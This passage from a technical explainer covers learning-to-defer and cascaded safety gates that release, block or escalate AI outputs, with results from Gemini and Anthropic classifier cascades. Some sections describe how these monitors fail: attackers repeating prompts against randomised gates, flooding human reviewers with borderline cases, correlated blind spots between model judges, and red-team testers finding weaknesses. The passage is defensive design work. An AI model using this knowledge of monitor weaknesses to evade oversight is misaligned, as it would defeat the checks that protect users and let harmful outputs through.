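Suppose an output is acceptable with probability 0.9 and the reviewer would judge it correctly with probability 0.95. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the three shares approach 0.9, 0.1 and 0.95, each divided by their sum of 1.95, which gives 0.46 for "acceptable", 0.05 for "harmful" and 0.49 for "defer". "Defer" has the largest share, which is correct because the reviewer is more likely to be right than a gate that accepts the output.

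The shares are awkward to interpret as probabilities. The reviewer's estimated accuracy is q(defer) divided by 1 − q(defer), so if a poorly fitted network gives "defer" a share of 0.6, the estimate is 150%. The *one-vs-all* loss, which Mao, Mohri and Zhong trace to Verma and Nalisnick (2022), avoids this by training a separate yes-or-no classifier for each option. The classifier for "defer" estimates the probability that the reviewer will be right, so its output always lies between 0 and 1. Because the classifiers are separate, the probabilities for the ordinary labels no longer have to add up to one.

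A "defer" class may mean only that a case is unclear. In *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, Chandrasekaran (2026) trained a model to answer "yes", "no" or "TBD", using training data that labelled cases "TBD" when they had too little evidence. The model was right on 82.6% of test cases. But the "TBD" label doesn't show whether a reviewer would do better, and it doesn't include the price of a review.

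### What consistency guarantees

A surrogate loss is *Bayes-consistent* if minimizing it over all possible functions also minimizes the deferral loss. The cross-entropy and one-vs-all losses both have this property. But a gate can learn only the functions its network can represent, and the one that minimizes the surrogate may do poorly on the deferral loss.

Mozannar and Sontag illustrated this with two groups of data and a linear classifier too simple to fit both. The reviewer judged one group as well as the data allowed, so the classifier should have concentrated on the other. In 200 simulated trials, training with the standard surrogate loss produced a system no more accurate than one whose classifier was trained without regard to the reviewer, because the loss still rewarded fitting every label. A version of the loss that ignored the true label whenever the reviewer was right produced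 a system 6.4 percentage points more accurate than the separately trained one.

Two stronger properties account for the model's limits. A surrogate has *realizable H-consistency* if, whenever some model in a limited class H has zero deferral loss, minimising the surrogate within H finds such a model. An *H-consistency bound* limits a model's excess deferral loss in terms of its excess surrogate loss, allowing for what H can represent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) report that the cross-entropy and one-vs-all losses lack realizable H-consistency. They prove that a third loss, from 2023, has it and is also Bayes-consistent.

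If every review adds to the deferral loss, that loss can be zero only when the gate decides every case correctly without deferring. Realizable consistency therefore gives no assurance when a designer would want a reviewer.

### Joint and two-stage training

*Joint training* fits the classifier and the deferral rule together, while *two-stage training* fixes the classifier first and then learns only the rule. Liu, Regol and colleagues argue in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) that separate training wastes data because each classifier learns about cases it will never have to decide. Mozannar and Sontag's results on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, are consistent with this argument. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% when separate networks estimated the classifier's and the reviewer's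 confidence. With the full training set, joint training's average advantage was about one percentage point.

Accuracy alone can make a system that defers a lot look better than it is. In another of their tests, where the simulated reviewer matched an average human annotator, the joint system was right on 96.3% of images and the separate one on 95.1%. But the joint system deferred 48% of the images, while the separate one deferred only 21%. The extra accuracy justifies the extra reviews only if the burden of a review is less than about 4% of the harm from an error.

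The language model whose outputs a gate checks normally stays fixed. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* that retraining large models together with a deferral rule can be prohibitively expensive, and that the models' training data may be private. A developer could still train the gate's small harm classifier jointly with the deferral rule. But the classifier might then be less accurate on the outputs that the current reviewer handles well, and the developer would have to retrain it after changing the reviewer. In two-stage training, the developer trains the classifier first and then the deferral rule, so a new reviewer requires only a new deferral rule.

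A learned deferral rule can do worse than a threshold on confidence. Yu and colleagues tested both on a fixed classifier that predicted whether the Columbia River would be warm enough to stress salmon. They set the penalty for a missed warm day at 100 times that of a review, and the penalty for a false alarm at three times. Their learned estimate of error risk ranked the classifier's errors slightly better than confidence did, but deferring by it gave an average penalty of 0.567 reviews a day, against 0.416 for Chow's confidence rule. For days the classifier called safe, the threshold for review was an error risk of 1%, and the training data contained only about 98 errors from which to estimate such small risks. Rules trained with two surrogate losses adapted from joint training had penalties of 1.05 and 1.31 reviews a day, more than the one review a day of sending every case to a perfect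 reviewer.

A classifier combined with a reviewer can also treat groups less evenly than either would alone. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a reviewer who flagged hateful and offensive tweets and was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on others. The gap between the two groups' false-positive rates was 3 percentage points for the reviewer, 23 for the classifier and 45 for a system that deferred to whichever was more confident. If a system withholds what it flags, these false positives are false blocks, so a designer should measure them by group after adding the reviewer, not just before.

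### Unequal costs

The cross-entropy loss with a "defer" class treats a leak and a false block as equally bad. Mozannar and Sontag also gave a version for arbitrary costs. For each training example, the developer lists the cost of every action, and the loss is the sum over the actions of

−(highest cost on the list − cost of this action) × log q(action)

For a gate, the actions are "acceptable" (release), "harmful" (block) and "defer". Take L = 1,000, F = 1 and D = 0.5. If an output is acceptable and the reviewer would judge it correctly, the loss is 0 for releasing, 1 for blocking and 0.5 for deferring, so the weights on the three actions are 1, 0 and 0.5. If an output is harmful and the reviewer would miss it, the losses are 1,000, 0 and 1,000.5, so nearly all the weight is on blocking.

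*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil et al., 2026) proves a guarantee for a similar loss that chooses among fixed experts, each of which can have any bounded error cost plus a fee. Releasing and blocking fit this framework as two experts with no fee, one that always answers "acceptable" and one that always answers "harmful". The paper's loss subtracts each cost from a fixed upper limit rather than from the highest cost on each example's list. Both versions are Bayes-consistent, but they give very different training targets. The table shows the ideal shares for an output with p = 0.005, using the same fallible reviewer as before and a fixed limit of 1,000.5.

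| Action | Expected cost | Share, fixed limit | Share, highest cost per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 5 | 0.3324 | 0.089 |
| Block | 0.995 | 0.3338 | 0.445 |
| Defer | 0.770 | 0.3338 | 0.465 |

With the fixed limit, deferring beats blocking by less than 0.0001, a difference a network could easily fail to learn. Using each example's highest cost instead widens the gap to about 0.02.

The guarantee is also loose when leaks have a high cost. It limits the excess cost per output to at most 2√(Cu), where C is the upper limit on cost and u is the excess surrogate loss. The chemistry assistant's original gate costs about 0.011 per output. Guaranteeing a cost within 0.001 of the best possible would require u below about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, even though the surrogate loss itself is above 3,000.

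Several guarantees for equally bad errors also hold when some errors are worse than others, provided that review itself adds no loss. The developer weights each harmful training example by L and each acceptable one by F, so that every error, by the gate or the reviewer, counts in proportion to the loss it causes. Bayes consistency holds for any mix of examples, including the reweighted one.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, allow the cost of deferring to vary but assume that it never exceeds the cost of a classifier error. When D is positive, a review that ends in an error breaks this assumption because the cost of deferring then includes both the review and the error.

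| Surrogate loss | Classifier's own errors | Cost of deferring | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with "defer" | Equal | Reviewer's errors only | Bayes consistency |
| One-vs-all | Equal | Reviewer's errors only | Bayes consistency |
| Mao and colleagues' 2023 family | Equal | Any, up to the cost of an error | H-consistency bounds |
| Cost-weighted cross-entropy | Any | Any | Bayes consistency |
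| Choice among fixed experts | Any bounded cost | Any bounded cost | Bayes consistency with an explicit bound |

Only the last two rows directly cover a gate with unequal error costs and paid reviews, and neither accounts for a limited model. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) proves stronger results for two-stage training with costs that vary by case. With two fixed experts, it proves both H-consistency properties, and this result would cover a gate that either blocks or defers.

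A simpler approach is to estimate p, m and w separately and put them into the formulas. The designer can then check each estimate against data and change L, F or D without retraining. This approach has no guarantee beyond the accuracy of the estimates, but neither of the trained alternatives has a useful guarantee when a leak is 1,000 times as bad as a false block.

### Several reviewers

With several reviewers, the gate calculates the expected cost of deferring to each one and compares the lowest with the expected costs of releasing and blocking. Suppose the reviewers are the fallible chemist from before and a stronger model that costs 0.05 per review, misses 10% of harmful outputs and wrongly blocks 5% of acceptable ones. The gate should release below p = 0.00011, defer to the model up to about 0.0084, defer to the chemist up to 0.0094 and block above that. The chemist is more accurate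 than the model, but the extra accuracy justifies the higher fee only in a narrow range. "Deferring to a stronger model" covers measured systems of this kind, including chains that consult one reviewer after another.

Adding reviewers to the cross-entropy loss makes the network concentrate on easy cases where reviewers agree, although the choice to defer matters in the hard cases. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that each reviewer who is right about an example adds another term to the loss. If six of eight reviewers are right, the example counts seven times as much as in ordinary training.

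One earlier fix rewards only the correct reviewer with the highest score. Training then pushes down the scores of the other correct reviewers, so a small early lead can become permanent and a rare specialist may never get any cases. Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate the label probabilities together and each reviewer's accuracy separately. In their tests on synthetic data, images and forest-cover records, their method was the only one that stayed stable as they added reviewers and kept rare specialists in use.

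Even with a sound loss, a learned rule can defer too often to the expert who is best on most cases. Cortes and colleagues counter this by setting a separate margin for each expert, the amount by which its score must beat the others' in training. When they tested the method on routing exam questions among language models, it sent suitable questions to small models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, whereas earlier methods overused the expensive model. *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs* (Montreuil, Heng and colleagues, 2026) also reports a better balance of accuracy and cost when a learned rule allocates reading-comprehension questions among models.

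All these methods require each reviewer's judgment of every training case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that consistency results usually assume these judgments are available, although collecting them costs money. For a gate, collecting them means paying several reviewers to judge the same outputs.

### A surrogate that picks the wrong expert

A reviewer may also need extra information, such as the user's earlier conversations, which takes time or money to fetch. The gate then has to choose a reviewer and decide whether to fetch the information. A natural surrogate loss multiplies a loss for the first choice by a loss for the second. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues proved that a gate trained on this product can select the wrong reviewer, however much training data it has.

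In one example, the first expert has a cost of 0.10 without the extra information and 0.90 with it, while the second has a cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the information. With exponential losses, however, the product surrogate scores each expert at twice the square root of the product of its two costs. The first expert scores 0.60 and the second 0.40, so the rule selects the second, at twice the minimum cost. The first expert's score is higher because it includes the 0.90 cost of an option that nobody would use. Scoring every combination of expert and information as a separate action avoids this mistake.

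### Deferring part of an output

An expert can take over part of an answer instead of all of it. In *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, Rayan and Tewari (2025) studied two ways to do this while keeping the original model fixed. In *token-level deferral*, the expert supplies individual tokens and the model continues from them. In *one-time deferral*, the deferral rule chooses a point in the sequence and the expert completes the rest. They proved Bayes consistency for surrogate losses for both methods. On news summaries and route-planning problems, partial deferral gave a better trade-off between cost and quality than deferring the whole task.

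In both methods the expert writes text instead of judging it, so in a gate a stronger model would suit that role better than a person. The token-level loss averages over tokens, which makes sense for a summary, where each bad word does a little damage. It is a poor measure for a synthesis route, which can be dangerous even though no single token is. One-time deferral fits such cases better because its loss can score everything the model wrote before the handover as a whole. The gate could release the harmless introduction to an answer and let the stronger model write the rest.

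## Deferring to a stronger model

A stronger model can review far more outputs than people can, but running it on all traffic is expensive. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every exchange with a model as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost of the service. A cascade runs a cheap classifier on every output and defers only some, such as those that score between two thresholds, to the stronger model.

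### What a cascade leaks and blocks

A cascade's error rates are

leak rate = share of harmful outputs the first stage releases + share it defers × second stage's miss rate on those

false-block rate = share of acceptable outputs the first stage blocks + share it defers × second stage's false-block rate on those

Many cascades have no upper threshold, so the first stage can only release or defer. Suppose it releases 2% of harmful outputs and the second stage misses 10% of the remaining 98%. The cascade then releases 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10, or 11.8%, of harmful outputs. Halving the second stage's misses would cut this to 6.9%, but even with a perfect second stage, the cascade would still release the 2% that the first stage doesn't defer.

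The false-block rate falls instead, because the cascade blocks an acceptable output only if both stages flag it. If the first stage flags 10% of acceptable outputs and the second blocks 0.5% of those, the false-block rate is 0.05%. For the chemistry assistant, that means about 12 leaks and 500 false blocks a day. The second stage would have to review about 100,000 outputs a day, which is feasible for a model but not for a team of chemists.

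The first stage can therefore have a very low threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test sets, and relied on the second stage to release the harmless exchanges that the first stage also flagged.

A cascade without an upper threshold cannot leak less than its second stage would alone. Any harmful output that the second stage would miss gets out whether the first stage releases it or defers it. The cascade's benefits are less computation and fewer false blocks. To reduce leaks as well, the designer has to let the first stage's score affect the final verdict, either through an upper threshold or by averaging the two stages' scores.

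The saving in computing costs depends on how much the first stage defers. *CT0* (2026), which describes a cybersecurity model that can give a quick verdict or write out a full answer, derives the break-even point. A cascade costs less than running the second stage on everything if

share deferred < 1 − (cost of first stage ÷ cost of second stage)

If the first stage costs a third as much as the second, it saves money as long as it defers less than two thirds of the traffic.

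### Searching for the thresholds

Kramár and colleagues built a two-threshold cascade for prompts to Gemini, with a probe followed by a larger language model. They began with a simple deferral band that extended equally far on either side of the probe's usual cutoff. The best band is rarely symmetric, because missed attacks and false alarms have different weights and the probe may be more reliable at one end of its range.

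Trying every pair of thresholds on thousands of labelled prompts would be slow. Their faster method, whose core came from Gemini 3.0 Pro DeepThink and other models, works as follows:

1. Sort the labelled prompts by probe score and start by deferring all of them to the large model.
2. Going up from the lowest score, add up how much the total loss changes if the probe releases each prompt itself. Going down from the highest score, do the same for blocking.
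3. Plot each running total against the number of large-model calls saved, and replace each curve with its lower convex hull, the shape of a string pulled tight beneath the points.
4. Merge the straight segments of the two hulls in order of slope, starting with the lowest, until the probe handles everything.

The slope of a segment is the loss added for each call saved. A negative slope means the probe does better than the large model on those prompts.

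In an example with eight prompts, a missed attack has a loss of 3 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. The large model wrongly flags prompt 2 and misses the attack in prompt 7, so deferring every prompt to it gives a total loss of 4.

| Prompt, by rising probe score | Truth | Large model | Added loss if the probe releases it | Added loss if the probe blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmless | right | 0 | 1 |
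| 2 | harmless | wrong | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | harmless | right | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | attack | right | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | attack | right | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | harmless | right | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | attack | wrong | 0 | −3 |
| 8 | attack | right | 3 | 0 |

From the low end, the running total for releasing is 0, −1, −1, 2 and so on. From the high end, the total for blocking is 0, −3, −2, −2, −2 and so on. Looking one prompt ahead, neither end seems to offer an improvement, because handling prompt 1 or prompt 8 changes nothing. The hull avoids this problem by treating prompts 8 and 7 as a single step that saves two calls and lowers the loss by 3. Merging the segments gives this sequence:

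| Step | Added loss per call saved | Large-model calls left | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer everything | | 8 | 4 |
| Block 7 and 8 | −1.5 | 6 | 1 |
| Release 1 and 2 | −0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Release 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Block 4, 5 and 6 | +0.33 | 0 | 1 |

The cascade that defers only prompts 4, 5 and 6 makes no errors, while the large model alone makes two and the probe alone makes one. If each call adds a fixed penalty to the loss, the designer should add calls only while they reduce errors by more than that penalty per call. The best cascade makes three calls if the penalty is 0.2 and none if it is 0.5.

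Reaching a point partway along a segment requires randomising between the policies at its ends. Suppose the designer can make at most two calls, on average, for every eight prompts. The best fixed pair of thresholds that defers two prompts has a loss of 1. Randomly using the three-call cascade two thirds of the time and the probe alone one third of the time also averages two calls, but its average loss is 0.33.

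The lowest-loss cascade never needs randomisation. Mixing two cascades gives a loss between their individual losses, so the mixture cannot beat the better of the two. Fixed thresholds are also more secure, according to Kramár and colleagues, because an attacker can repeat a prompt until a randomised gate lets it through.

### Results for the Gemini cascade

The probe had a weighted error of 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 2.04%, using the weighting described in "Setting the costs of leaks and false blocks". A cascade of the two had a lower error than either, at about 1/50 of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. Deferring more prompts than that raised the error again.

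The improvement in accuracy is much less certain than the saving. The 95% confidence intervals overlap for most points on the cost and error curves, and the researchers drew the curves by sweeping thresholds on the test data, which may make the best point look slightly better than it is. The best cascade defers 8% of prompts according to the main text, but about 3% according to an appendix. If every call to Flash cost the same, deferring 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as deferring everything, so a cost of 1/50 fits the 3% figure better. Deferred prompts may also have been shorter than average.

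Cascades with Flash as the second stage beat those with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level, even though the comparison favored Pro by leaving out the cost of its reasoning. A designer should choose the second stage by its errors on the gate's own task, since general capability can be a poor guide.

### Anthropic's cascades

Cunningham and colleagues built two cascades to replace a single classifier that read each output together with its prompt. The first used a small language model to screen all exchanges and a classifier about three times its size to judge the roughly 10% it flagged. The second screened with a linear probe instead, which escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. The table gives compute use relative to an older system with separate input and output classifiers.

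| System | Escalated | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | none | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | none | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then classifier | about 10% | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | about 5.5% | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The first cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier, but the cascade design was responsible for only part of that reduction. An updated second-stage classifier used three times less compute even when run alone, so the cascade contributed a further factor of about 1.8. Screening all traffic with the small language model made up about 77% of the remaining compute. The probe, which adds almost no computation, removed most of that. The final system used about 40 times less compute than the single classifier.

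The final system refused only about 1% of the exchanges that its probe escalated. After escalation, it combined the two models' scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. On recorded attacks, a similar cascade that averaged the two scores let fewer attacks through than the classifier alone, with about a hundredth of the computation.

Anthropic also paid outside testers to try to defeat each system. They found serious weaknesses in the first cascade at about the same rate as in the single classifier. They spent over 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, but no method that drew detailed answers to all the test questions. The first cascade's rate would predict about 1.7 weaknesses in that many attempts, so finding one doesn't show that the final system is harder to defeat. There is better evidence that it uses much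 less computation without being noticeably weaker.

### When the first stage knows too little

A cascade saves little if its first stage is rarely both confident and correct. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) tested a cascade whose first stage was an 8-billion-parameter model that judged answers, mostly by choosing the best of two or four responses. The model deferred to Qwen3-32B when its calibrated confidence fell below a threshold, set to the lowest value at which the cascade kept at least 97% of Qwen3-32B's accuracy on calibration data.

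Across six benchmarks, the cascade escalated between 92.3% and 100% of cases. The table shows the three on which it kept more than about 2%, alongside the results of escalating the same share of cases at random.

| Benchmark | First judge alone | Strong judge alone | Escalated | Cascade | Random escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 54.9% | 86.8% | 93.3% | 85.4% | 84.8% |
| RewardBench 2, in pairs | 59.3% | 82.7% | 92.3% | 81.8% | 80.9% |
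| RM-Bench | 50.8% | 76.0% | 95.4% | 74.1% | 74.9% |

The first judge was close to guessing, and calibration correctly lowered its confidence, so it could safely keep almost no cases. The 97% requirement made this nearly inevitable. On RewardBench, even random escalation would have to send about 92% of cases to the strong judge to meet it. By the break-even rule, a cascade that escalates 92.3% of cases saves money only if its first judge costs less than 7.7% as much as the second. Nandakishore did not compare the two judges' costs.

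The fast verdicts in *CT0* were much more useful. On one task they were 94.8% accurate overall, and deferring the 15% of cases with scores between 0.3 and 0.7 raised accuracy on the rest to 99.6%. But on another task, judging the findings of security tests, the model's cascade deferred half the cases and still did 8 percentage points worse than the better of its two modes alone.

Low confidence also doesn't indicate whether the second stage would do better, as "Learning when to defer" explained. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) trained a second probe to predict this directly, in a cascade that screened inputs for high-stakes situations. For each training example, they subtracted the probability the first probe assigned to the correct label from the probability the larger model assigned to it. The second probe learned to predict this difference, and the cascade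 deferred an input when the predicted difference was large enough.

In one example, the first probe correctly gave a wrist scan report a low score, but a rule based on uncertainty deferred the report to the larger model, which got it wrong. In another, the first probe gave a confident but wrong score to an exchange about damaging a car. The uncertainty rule did not defer that case, but the new rule did, and the larger model corrected the mistake.

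With up to 35% of inputs deferred, the new rule was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the uncertainty rule when the second stage was a strong model. The gain was 6.6 points when the second stage was a weak model, less accurate overall than the probe. The rule also stopped deferring to the weak model at about 35% of inputs, even when allowed to defer 80%. The rank correlation between its predictions and the true benefit was only 0.33 for the strong model and 0.57 for the weak one. "Certifying a leak rate from a finite sample" covers this method's guarantees.

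### Shared blind spots

The stronger model's average error rate can understate its error rate on deferred cases, because cases that are hard for one model are often hard for another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Pairing the two best models available may therefore add less protection than one would expect from their separate scores.

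Other tests have found similar overlap in models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

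*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap for gates on AI agents' actions. The test set included 560 actions that a gate should have blocked. Yang combined gates so that an action got through only if every gate missed it. In the table, a request for human review counts as a catch.

| Pair of gates | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
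|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The rules matched patterns in the text of an action and used no model, which probably explains why their errors overlapped so little with the judge's. Yang could not determine how much of the overlap between judges came from a shared weakness and how much from some actions being harder. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the overlap, depending on the method.

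A gate's accuracy on its own also failed to predict how much it would add to another gate. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule gate's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting requests for review as misses, but the extra rules caught no harmful action that a group of three judges had missed. A designer choosing a second gate should therefore test it on the first gate's misses.

In Yang's study, one judge asked for human review of 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Counting those requests as catches instead of misses reversed five of the study's conclusions, each time in favour of that judge. The right count depends on whether a person will actually review the action.

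Independent errors on a fixed test set are also weak evidence of how the two gates will perform against attackers, who can look for actions that both gates miss. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a set from outside their usual subjects.

Shared errors affect a cascade differently from a group of gates that can each block. If the first stage can only release or defer, a harmful output leaks if either stage would miss it, so outputs that both would miss add no more leaks than outputs that only one would miss. But shared false alarms remove much of the cascade's advantage, because the second stage then blocks many of the acceptable outputs that the first one flagged. If the first stage can also block, or its score counts in the final verdict, it can catch some of the second stage's misses, but only where the two stages miss different outputs. The error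 rates in the cascade formulas should be measured on the outputs that the second stage receives.

### Handing over before the answer is finished

The cascades so far choose a reviewer for a prompt, an action or an answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) considers a small model that can hand a task to a stronger one while still writing its answer. Waiting provides more evidence about whether the small model will succeed, but each extra token uses more compute. Choosing when to stop gathering evidence and act is an *optimal stopping* problem.

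Let b be the current estimate of the chance that the small model's finished answer will be right, and s the chance that the stronger model would be right. A wrong answer costs L, handing over costs D, and each of the n remaining tokens costs c. If the only alternative is to finish the answer, handing over is cheaper when

D + (1 − s)L < nc + (1 − b)L

which rearranges to

b < s − D/L + nc/L

In Shaikh's simulation, L = 1, D = 0.15, s = 0.9 and c = 0.002, and answers are 40 tokens long. The threshold is about 0.83 after the first token and 0.75 at the end. The small model starts with a 60% chance of success, so this rule hands over 62% of the tasks after a single token.

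That is too early, because the rule ignores the option of writing one more token and then deciding. The next token leaves b unchanged on average, but it may move b far enough up or down to make the right choice clear. The optimal rule accounts for this by working backwards from the last token, where the choice is between handing over and giving the answer. At each earlier token, the expected cost of continuing is c plus the average cost of the best choice at the next token, over all the evidence that might appear. The model hands over if the expected cost of doing so is lower than that of continuing.

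With these costs, the optimal threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 for almost the whole answer, then jumps to 0.75 at the end. The optimal rule handed over 40% of tasks and got 96.0% right, while the simpler rule handed over 68% and got 93.4% right. With more expensive tokens, the optimal threshold can start high, fall and rise again.

These results depend on a good estimate of b. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing answers look like successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of tasks handed to the stronger model also fell, from 47% to 37%, because the small model kept tasks it was confidently getting wrong.

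Shaikh then tested the idea on 257 programming tasks, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could hand tasks over to a 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model solved 80.9% of all the tasks but only 55.7% of those that the smaller one failed. A designer who used the larger model's overall failure rate of 19.1% would underestimate its failure rate on those tasks, which was 44.3%. Even with a perfect handover rule, the two models could solve only 83.3% of the 257 tasks.

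Handing over to the stronger model partway through an answer reached about 75% accuracy with 30.2% fewer generated tokens than waiting for the small model to finish. This comparison counted tokens from both models equally, but the reduction came mainly from abandoning the small model's answers early, so the saving in money would probably be smaller. The test also used a single constant threshold, so it did not show whether the optimal rule works better with real models.

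A designer could use the same calculation to decide when a gate should defer an output that is still streaming. The loss from waiting would then have to include any harmful text the user reads in the meantime.

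## Deferring to people with limited time

A company can buy more computation to have a model review more outputs, but a team of chemists can read only a limited number each day. The thresholds derived so far are based on a fixed cost per review, D, but once reviewers are busy, each deferral also delays the cases behind it.

Suppose the chemistry assistant's gate defers 4,000 outputs a day to a team that can review 4,100. If outputs arrive at random and review times vary randomly, the average time to a decision is about 1/(4,100 − 4,000) of a day, or 14 minutes. This standard formula treats the team as one fast reviewer working round the clock. If a small threshold change adds 90 deferrals a day, the average for all deferred outputs rises to a tenth of a day, or 2.4 hours. At D = 0.5, those 90 reviews would have seemed to add a loss of only 45, because D leaves out the delay they cause for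 other outputs. With more than 4,100 deferrals a day, the queue grows without limit.

Reviewers' time can also determine which model a company can use. Chatrath and colleagues compared two agents that were almost equally accurate, but one needed review on 39.2% of audits to meet the reliability target. A clinic with time to review 35% of its audits could use only the other agent.

### A threshold that moves with the backlog

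Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add a queue to the decision problem. In each round a question arrives, a language model answers it, and the gate either releases the answer or defers the question to an expert. The gate has no option to block. In a simple version of the model, four numbers matter:

- L, the cost of releasing a wrong answer
- c, the cost of a review
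- h, the cost of keeping one case waiting for one round
- μ, the chance that the expert finishes a case in a given round

Let p be the probability that the answer is wrong. Saketos and colleagues proved that the best policy defers when the expected cost of an error, pL, exceeds the *marginal cost of deferral*, which is c plus the expected rise in all future costs from adding one case to the queue. This marginal cost grows with the backlog, so the gate should release riskier answers when more cases are waiting.

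In general, a computer has to find the marginal cost by working backwards from the last round. If no further cases arrive, there is a simple formula. Each review takes 1/μ rounds on average, so a new case with b others ahead of it leaves the queue after (b + 1)/μ rounds. It has no holding cost in the round when it arrives, so the marginal cost is

c + h[(b + 1)/μ − 1]

With L = 100, c = 1, h = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, this is 1.5 when the queue is empty, so the gate should defer answers with more than a 1.5% chance of being wrong. When nine cases are waiting, it is 10.5, and the threshold rises to 10.5%.

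Later cases raise these thresholds, because the new case delays them too. Suppose the gate will defer another case with probability a in each later round, whatever the backlog. The new case then makes the queue one longer until it next empties, and the marginal cost becomes

c + h(b + 1 − μ)/(μ − a)

| Cases waiting | No later deferrals | Later deferrals in 25% of rounds | Later deferrals in 40% of rounds |
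|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 2% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 10% | 23.5% |
| 9 | 10.5% | 20% | 48.5% |

The last two columns overstate the effect for a gate that defers less as the queue grows, as the best policy does. Even in the first column, a fixed threshold of 5% errs in both directions. With an empty queue, it releases answers with a 4% chance of error, for an expected loss of 4, when deferring them would give a loss of 1.5. With nine cases waiting, it defers answers with a 6% chance of error, for a loss of 10.5, when releasing them would give an expected loss of 6.

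Saketos and colleagues used 50,000 medical exam questions to compare two learning rules that differed only in whether they took account of the expert's backlog. They measured each rule's *regret*, its extra loss compared with the best policy for someone who already knows how accurate the model is at each confidence level. A wrong answer counted as a loss of 1. When the expert finished every case before the next one arrived, both rules had a regret of 42. When the expert had a 20% chance of finishing a case in each round, regret was 36 for the rule that tracked the queue and 8,605 for the one that ignored it.

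An attacker can also make a gate without a block option release riskier outputs by flooding the reviewers with borderline cases. If the gate can block, the marginal cost replaces D in both earlier thresholds. With L = 1,000 and F = 1, raising the marginal cost from 0.5 to 0.95 moves the lower threshold only from 0.0005 to 0.00095, but lowers the upper one from 0.5 to 0.05. A backlog therefore causes mostly false blocks and few extra leaks.

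### Learning only from reviewed cases

The rule requires the probability that each answer is wrong, which a new gate has to learn. In Saketos and colleagues' model, nobody checks released answers. The gate gets feedback on whether an answer was right only if it defers, and only after the expert has worked through the queue. This *selective feedback* can stop a gate from learning.

Suppose the model is right on 70% of questions at some confidence level, and the gate should release answers only if their accuracy is above 80%. The gate starts by deferring these answers to an expert. If the first answer the expert reviews is right, which happens 70% of the time, the estimated accuracy is 100% and the gate begins releasing every answer at that level. Once the expert has cleared any cases already in the queue, no more labels arrive to correct the estimate. If the estimate is too low, the gate keeps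 deferring, and the new labels correct it.

In 100 runs with a small model on competition maths, a gate that relied on plain averages deferred between 15% and 31% of questions, and its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658. The runs that deferred least generally had the highest regret. Random audits of released outputs could supply the missing labels, as "Keeping the guarantee when traffic changes" explains.

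Saketos and colleagues' algorithm, *KL-PBD*, instead uses a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy. For each confidence level, let N be the number of reviewed answers and â the share that were right. The estimate is the lowest accuracy, q, for which

N × [â ln(â/q) + (1 − â) ln((1 − â)/(1 − q))] ≤ ln T + ln ln T

where T is the total number of rounds. The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the observed share. The gate then follows the best policy for these low estimates, including the effect of the queue.

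With T = 100,000, 20 right answers out of 20 give an estimate of only 50%, and 100 out of 100 give 87%. A gate that releases answers at 98.5% accuracy, the threshold for an empty queue in the earlier example, would need about 920 right answers in a row. If it could release only outputs with a harm probability below 0.0005, it would need about 28,000 reviewed outputs at one score level, none of them harmful. The method is therefore better suited to common errors than to rare, very harmful leaks.

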